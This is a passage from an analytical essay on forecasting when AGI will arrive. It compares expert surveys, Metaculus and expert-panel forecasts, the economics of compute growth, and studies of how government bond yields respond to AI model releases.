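| High-level machine intelligence | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Typical respondents therefore put HLMI 20 years away if they chose the year and 40 years away if they chose the probability. The form of the question would not make this much difference to people with a settled view of the date, so most respondents were probably working out an answer on the spot.

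Adamczewski combines both milestones into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is fairer than quoting only 2047, as most reports of the survey do. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and it doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave full automation of tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The survey can't narrow the date to within several decades, but it is better evidence of changes in opinion, because its wording stayed almost the same from one year to the next.

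### Metaculus

Surveys take months to run, while a forecasting website can show a new median every day. The best-known forecast of this kind is on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction and revise it later. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions:

- It can pass as human in a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges who ask deliberately difficult questions.
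- It can control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on the academic test MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

A system could meet all four without being able to do most paid work. Another could do nearly every office job and still fail because it couldn't build the car.

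Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of this sort began about 50 years out, or around 2070 if counted from 2020. When the question had 1,499 forecasters, the median was April 2030. By October 2025, with about 1,800 people taking part, the median had moved more than three years later, to October 2033. A copy of the page saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows September 2032.

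A play-money market that copies the criteria, also called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has shown an expected date of 2036. This date is an average, and a few people who think AGI is a century away can pull it much later than a median. So the two crowds may disagree less than their dates suggest.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits members for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel instead of letting people volunteer. The panel includes AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, and the institute surveys the public for comparison. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are probably more considered than those of the AI Impacts respondents.

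In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and gave them a definition to apply. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labor, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks.

The experts' median date of 2050 answers a narrower question than it seems to, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is then roughly

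0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

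The panel has revised its views slowly. The institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Caution about 2040 is reasonable, but the panel has also been too cautious about nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached the experts' 2030 forecast for a hard programming test soon after the survey closed.

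Even a carefully designed question is easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert could answer 23% and still be nearly certain that the majority would not choose it. The institute corrected the wording.

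| Group | Asked | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, if achieved before 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, if achieved before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Conversation, two tests and robotic assembly | 2032 |

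Metaculus has the earliest date, even though its target is the only one that explicitly includes a robotics test and the institute's panel excludes physical work altogether. The Metaculus tests are easier in other ways, but who answers probably matters too, because people who forecast AI in their free time are likely to have been interested in it already. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who chose to enter its previous forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those with early dates predicted that year's developments about as well as everyone else, so they were not obviously better informed.

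### Ninety-five past predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. They found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon. Dates chosen for this reason would contain no information about AI.

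Surveys don't show the same cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years out. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that the computer scientist Donald Michie took at a lecture series in London in 1972, in which most respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey put it 45 years away. Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions that people had chosen to publish, and someone who thinks human-level AI is 50 years away has little reason to publish a prediction. The cluster may therefore reflect which predictions get published more than what researchers believe.

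The finding about experts depends on who counts as an expert. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a median forecast of 2040, and the people who worked specifically on AGI gave the earliest dates. Few people would choose that work if they thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, while only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

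Forecasters in the AI Impacts surveys and on Metaculus may be wrong, but they are not repeating the old habit of always placing AGI about 20 years away. In the surveys, the predicted distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. On Metaculus it has fallen from about 50 years to between six and seven. The 2023 survey figure is inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, but a group that always answered "about 20 years" would not have said 45 in 2016.

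### A trial of developers' impressions

Forecasters who use AI every day may still misjudge its progress. In early 2025, METR tested how well 16 experienced programmers could judge AI's effect on their speed. They worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After doing the work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

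The slowdown applies to programmers who already knew their code thoroughly and were using early-2025 tools. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where AI would help most.

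The trial is therefore poor evidence about what AI can do now, but the gap between impression and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. When employees of an AI company report that AI has doubled their output, a forecaster can't assume that the company's research has sped up nearly as much.

### Is belief in early AGI a social phenomenon?

Some skeptics think belief in early AGI spreads mainly for social reasons. They describe a close community of researchers, bloggers and company founders who read the same posts and admire bold predictions, so the expected wait shrinks from ten years to five to three without much new evidence. Company leaders also benefit, because investors pay more for a business that might build AGI. Experts outside this community are often less convinced. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the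 field's main professional society, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives this argument some support. If researchers had carefully updated their views on new evidence, their dates for specific tasks should have moved too. Of the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both 2022 and 2023, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones. The average change was only one year, while HLMI moved by 13 years and full automation by 48. The vaguest and most distant milestones moved furthest, as one would expect if the change partly reflected mood. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years and had less room to move.

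Defenders reply that forecast dates moved earlier after observable progress. The HLMI date barely changed for six years, then moved much earlier around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Metaculus median has moved later as well as earlier, whereas a community that was only talking itself into earlier dates should have drifted steadily in one direction. Lifland and his colleagues also named the evidence that changed their minds in November 2026, so others can dispute it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

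This reply is a strong answer to the claim that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. It is weaker on how much they should have changed their minds, because ChatGPT brought publicity as well as progress, and the survey can't separate their effects. Correct forecasts about test scores and revenue over 18 months also don't show that AGI is close. Belief that AGI is close and doubt about it can both spread socially and still be right. An academic whose colleagues laugh at AGI, for example, has a social reason to give a late date.

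### Forecasters who read one another

How much weight to give the agreement among surveys, crowd forecasts and compute models depends on how closely their errors are correlated. Suppose that n forecasters have errors of the same typical size and that the correlation between any two of them is r. Averaging their forecasts is then as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

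If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.25, averaging 1,800 forecasts is only about as accurate as averaging four independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because an average can't remove an error that everyone shares. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI forecasts, since measuring the errors would require knowing when AGI will arrive.

The events of November 2026 show how forecasts come to share an error. In their update, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027, largely because of METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. A reader who starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, or odds of 1 to 4, and triples those odds because of METR's estimate reaches 3 to 4, or 43%. If the reader triples the odds again for the update, and once more for a crowd forecast that moved in response to both, they reach 27 to 4, or 87%. Counting the same evidence two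 extra times accounts for 44 of those 87 percentage points.

Reading other people's work still makes individual forecasters better informed, but they can write down a date before looking at anyone else's, then explain which evidence changed it. The AI Impacts surveys come closer to this than Metaculus, which displays the crowd's estimate beside the question. Survey respondents apparently hadn't discussed their forecasts much with each other, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although their answers were spread across centuries.

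### Beliefs that move money and talent

Beliefs about AI's prospects can affect its progress by changing how much funding it gets. In 1973, a year after Michie's poll, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its promoters had promised. Most British universities soon lost public funding for AI research, which slowed the field. Optimism now draws money into AI companies, so a forecast that AGI will arrive early can help bring that about.

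Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. These answers are also impressions, and they varied widely. But if they are roughly right, a loss of confidence among investors would delay AGI more than a similar loss among scientists.

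People who expect AGI soon don't always want to speed it up. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. A researcher who favors a slowdown may also stay at an AI company, reasoning that rivals would carry on regardless. For judging whether AI companies are about to lose the people they need, resignations and failed recruitment would therefore be better evidence than opinions.

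## Is compute growth a cause or a result of economic conditions?

Growth in compute is both a cause of AI progress and a result of economic conditions. More compute makes AI more capable, and companies buy more compute because they expect more capable AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at an annual rate of about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success started a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips kept improving throughout, so most of the slowdown came from changes in how many chips companies wanted and could get.

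A forecast that extends the compute trend therefore contains an economic forecast. How much this matters depends on how much of the growth comes from higher spending rather than better hardware.

### Dividing the growth in compute

CeSIA reports that training compute grows 4.2 times a year and that hardware improves 1.35 times a year. If the hardware figure is read as improvement per dollar, the rest of the growth is

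4.2 / 1.35 ≈ 3.1

This factor of 3.1 is mostly growth in spending, because developers pay for more chips and use them for longer. With Epoch AI's newer yearly growth factors, 5 for compute and 1.49 for hardware, the remaining factor is 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 21% of the growth in compute with the older rates and 25% with the newer ones.

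According to a separate Epoch AI analysis of training runs since 2018, each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Longer runs also cost money, because they keep chips from being used for other work, but they don't require a new data center. Once runs reach their practical limit of about nine months, developers will have to buy chips even faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

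### If spending stopped growing

In the earlier example, closing a millionfold gap in effective compute took 5.5 years. Suppose instead that developers keep spending the same amount on each training run and stop making runs longer. Hardware still improves 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times, so effective compute grows 4.05 times a year:

ln(1,000,000) / ln(4.05) = 13.8 / 1.40 ≈ 9.9 years

This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast on a frozen budget, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

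Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that each algorithmic improvement makes the next one harder to find. A constant supply of experiments therefore produces shrinking percentage gains, and in the long run the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. If spending were frozen, compute would grow at 21% of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion, so efficiency would multiply by about 1.26 each year instead of 3.

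| Scenario | Years to close the gap, older rates | Years to close the gap, newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms unaffected | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms slow in proportion | 26 | 21 |

The link between compute and algorithms therefore matters much more than the direct effect of the freeze. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

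Two larger changes produced most of the explained gain. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was the better division of compute between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Both help more at larger scales. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from running the same algorithms on more chips. But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusion about frontier models relies on a long extrapolation.

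*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a more optimistic model, in which the pace of research depends on the amount of compute rather than its growth. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and more capable AI also speeds up research. Freezing compute would stop it from adding to the acceleration but would not slow research down. If compute doubles every six months, the interval between an automated coder and AI that surpasses top human experts is about 18 months in the model. If research compute stays constant, the same equations give roughly two and a half years.

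These models differ on whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and the data don't settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labor. They can do so easily in its main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that allows for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute won't be the obstacle.

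Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. If that is right, AI progress still depends on companies buying more compute and hiring more people.

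### Moore's Law as a coordinated target

Hardware progress also depends on research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors kept doubling at a steady pace while research effort rose by roughly 7% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steady progress requires ever more research, in agriculture as well as in semiconductors.

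Moore's law also required coordination. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published joint roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve and by when. Moore mentioned these roadmaps when he called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the pace the law predicted, so they all spent the money to do so.

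Sales matter too, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post, attributed Moore's Law between 1995 and 2010 to growth of about 15% a year in processor shipments. It expected similar growth for AI hardware and attributed much of Nvidia's growth at the time to fads. It therefore predicted that the cost of AI computation would fall about tenfold per decade, which means 26% more computation per dollar each year. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending on AI chips has since grown by about 68% a year and performance per dollar by 49%. Both grew faster than the post expected, which fits its theory, though a few years of data can't confirm it. If the theory is right, a long industry-wide spending freeze would also slow hardware improvement, and even the 9.9 years would be too short.

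AI companies now use scaling laws somewhat as chipmakers used the roadmaps. A company estimates how much ten times as much compute would improve its models, expects its rivals to make the same calculation, and builds the data center. Forecasts can thus shape what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues discuss as one of the limitations of AGI forecasting. A forecast of a slowdown can also help bring it about, because lenders who expect one lend less.

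Sustaining Moore's Law took an 18-fold increase in effort over about four decades. The part of AI compute growth that doesn't come from better hardware is 3.1 times a year, which compounds to 18-fold in two and a half years. The long life of Moore's Law is therefore poor evidence that the trend in training compute will last.

### Can companies keep spending more?

Customers wanted more compute in early 2026 than companies could supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest data-center companies were not buying enough to meet demand, even with capital spending near $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Prices would have fallen if companies had been building more data centers than customers needed.

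AI developers are also earning more. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue, somewhat more than the almost $90 billion a year that their compute would cost. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing costs at just under $10 billion for July through September 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

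The current growth in AI compute spending would be hard to sustain. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it would pass $2.5 trillion a year by the autumn of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates that if their share starts at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will use about 80% within five years. Fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, well over 5% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

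The companies that build the data centers are already short of cash. Capital spending takes most of their operating profits, and The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. The $3 trillion covers future spending by five companies, including leases of up to 30 years. These commitments make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but for spending to keep growing, the companies need to sign new contracts each year, and they increasingly need outside funding to pay for them.

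Investors became less willing to provide funding in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than on November 5.

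The data centers now opening were planned long before the sell-off, so it has not yet shown up in the compute data. Epoch AI found some signs in October that growth in new capacity was slowing further, but they were not statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Nvidia's next chip. Lower share prices will matter most for companies that have to borrow or sell shares to expand.

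Physical limits would remain even if investors recovered their confidence. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, points out that AI already takes about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML's output lets chip production grow 20% a year from 2029 and chips improve 30% a year, compute will grow only about 50% a year. Electricity is also a constraint, because AI chips could use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40%.

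Spending more can ease some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years and could build far more if AI earned trillions. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰. The central estimate is about 1,800 times the compute used for Grok 4, just enough for fivefold yearly growth to continue until early 2030.

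New capacity also takes longer to build as it gets larger. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, while a large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors probably won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they want to see what the last increase earned before they fund the next. Longer construction delays that evidence. OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if the trend at the time had continued, but allowing for longer waits moved the date to about 2035. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

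### How long a slowdown would delay AGI

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The slowdown would delay AI completing month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI would reach that milestone later and more of the progress toward it would happen after compute growth slows.

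One assumption of the model was tested on two families of language models. Within each family, the models were trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute, although the gains weakened a little for the largest models. If that weakening is real, the delays would be longer, and AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

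Newer evidence makes their dates look too late. They assumed that time horizons double every seven months, but at METR's latest rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The acceleration also conflicts with the model, because compute growth did not double as well. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, time horizons may depend more closely on total compute from now on, because reinforcement learning already takes most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and its share can't grow much further.

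Suppose that in the millionfold example, the older growth rates last two more years, until the end of 2028, and compute then grows 50% a year because of the limit on lithography machines. The first two years shrink the gap by a factor of about 159, leaving a factor of about 6,300. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, closing the rest takes another 5.8 years, for a total of 7.8 years instead of 5.5. If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, the total is about 14 years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

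All of these estimates make AGI more likely in the next few years than in the years just after. Either AI becomes valuable enough by about 2030 to fund its own expansion, or the main source of progress weakens. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within a few years, a 30% chance that it will get there more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance to all other outcomes, but warns that these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points.

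### Why forecasters still start from compute

Forecasters who start from compute can accept that money drives its growth. Revenue, interest rates, export controls and investors' moods affect AI mainly by changing how much compute developers get. A data center with a million chips can train the same model whether its owner paid with profits or borrowed money, so a forecaster who knows the amount of compute may not need to know where the money came from.

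Compute is also easier to measure than most of its causes. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing the growth model of that name, also says that compute has a good record as a predictor. It cites scaling laws and the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation have beaten the alternatives throughout the history of AI.

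This is a strong argument for using compute to explain past progress and to judge what developers can do now. It is a weaker argument for extrapolating from compute, because a summary variable predicts poorly when its causes are about to change. OpenAI's three figures would be the same whether lenders in 2028 were generous or refused to lend at all. Compute also doesn't capture the other ways these causes affect AI. In a recession, for example, a company might lay off researchers but keep its chips running.

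Construction times largely determine how far ahead compute trends can be used to forecast. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open by the end of 2028 is already under construction or on order. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data center by January 2028. A forecast of AGI by 2028 therefore needs only modest assumptions about the economy. In the 5.5-year example, construction already under way covers only about the first two years. The remaining three and a half depend on future revenue, credit and chip production, which could change well before the compute data did.

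## Do bond yields respond to AI progress?

Chow and colleagues inferred investors' beliefs from the level of interest rates, which depends on many things besides AI. Looking only at how yields change when AI news arrives removes some of the other influences. If investors take transformative AI seriously, the release of an unexpectedly good model should change the price of a 20-year government bond within days or weeks, even though the bond has no direct connection to AI.

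### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. On average, yields at some maturities fell more than 0.1 percentage points below their level 30 trading days before the release, and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't explain the whole change.

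Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. Outside testers often get early access, so investors may have heard about the model in advance. But something unrelated to AI could also have caused the early fall.

Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether chance could explain the result. In the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same calendar years, repeated this 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced as large a change in yields. This test assumes that labs' release dates within a year are effectively random. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and moving the whole yield series forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. Because it needs more data after each release, it excludes models released after July 7, 2025.

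They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI moved earlier or later around that time. The table shows p-values, corrected for testing many maturities at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 15 days either side | Time shift, 30 days either side |
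|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. The evidence that they stay low for six weeks is weaker, because the pooled results for the longer window are not statistically significant.

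A significant fall in yields in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether yields fell further when the Metaculus date moved earlier by a larger amount. This relationship was statistically significant over the shorter window (corrected p = 0.003) but not over the longer one (corrected p = 0.441).

The result also held in several other checks. Dropping any single release made little difference, which matters because the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4's release could also have moved yields. Andrews and Farboodi also analyzed the 17 releases by year and found that yields fell around them in 2023, 2024 and 2025. However, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates, which is odd if these releases were important news about AI.

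### Good news and lower yields

The fall in yields is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Under the Ramsey rule, a release that brings AGI forecasts forward should raise yields, whether investors expect faster growth or extinction.

Disappointing releases should then lower yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around the 13 releases after which AGI forecasts moved later. They suggest these releases weren't really bad news. Another Metaculus question asked whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was almost always above 95% afterward.

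Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to calculate what investors would have to believe for yields to fall this much. They looked at real forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending that starts ten years from now. These fell by about 0.098 points per release compared with other dates. In the model,

change in rate = change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × change in expected yearly growth

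An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that extra money is worthless. The 2 is an assumed value for θ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If growth expectations account for the whole fall in yields, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points; if extreme outcomes account for it, the yearly chance of one fell by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but it would affect distant forward rates more than nearer ones, and there is almost no such difference in the data.

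This calculation treats the economy as one representative consumer and assumes that people can insure against every risk. It also assumes that AI's effect on growth is independent of when an extreme outcome might arrive, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt, because more effective AI would probably both raise growth and bring an extreme outcome sooner.

The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, so an investor who expected 2% a year in late 2022 would now expect about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 45% over 20 years. Few bond investors can have thought it that likely in 2022. The totals would be smaller if yields partly recovered between releases, but they are still a good reason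 to look for another explanation.

### Open and closed models

A study of a wider set of models makes it less likely that yields are responding to expectations of when AGI will arrive. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 24 closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The average change across all 47 releases was close to zero.

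AGI forecasts moved by similar amounts around the releases of open and closed models, so investors who cared only about when AGI would arrive should have reacted similarly to both. Investors may care more about who will profit. A closed model could concentrate the gains in a few companies, whereas an open one could spread them more widely and lead many firms to borrow to fund their own AI systems.

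Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi did find one, but the two studies use different models and periods. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, but the evidence was weaker. The rise in yields around open releases is also uncertain, since some of Björkegren's tests can't distinguish it from the general upward trend. And because he compared releases in several ways, the contrast between open and closed models may be partly due to chance.

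### Two models of how people save for automation

Economists can predict either higher or lower interest rates from the same expectation of AGI, depending on who they assume can invest in it. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which rates rise and another in which they fall.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts that interest rates will rise when households expect AGI. It assumes that machines will eventually take over all work and that each household's share of the machines' earnings will depend on its wealth at that moment. In the main version of the model, a household 10% richer than another gets 10% more. Each household therefore tries to own as much capital as possible before AGI arrives. Anyone who lends money gives up capital that would have increased their share, so they demand a higher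 interest rate.

| Timeline that households believe | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with it | 30-year rate without the race | 30-year rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus's | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

No household gains from this competition, because all of them start with the same wealth and save the same amount. They initially save about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real interest rates are far from the levels the model predicts, so either most people don't expect AGI that soon or they aren't competing in this way.

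Maresca's 2026 model, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, gives the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The main difference is that some people in the model live on wages and can't invest in risky assets such as shares. They expect automation to make their work less valuable, so they save as much as they can in safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down.

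The Ramsey rule can still hold in such an economy, but the growth rate that matters is the expected consumption growth of the people who buy safe bonds. Suppose impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1. If everyone expected their consumption to grow by 11% a year, the real rate would be 12%. If the bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the real rate is zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

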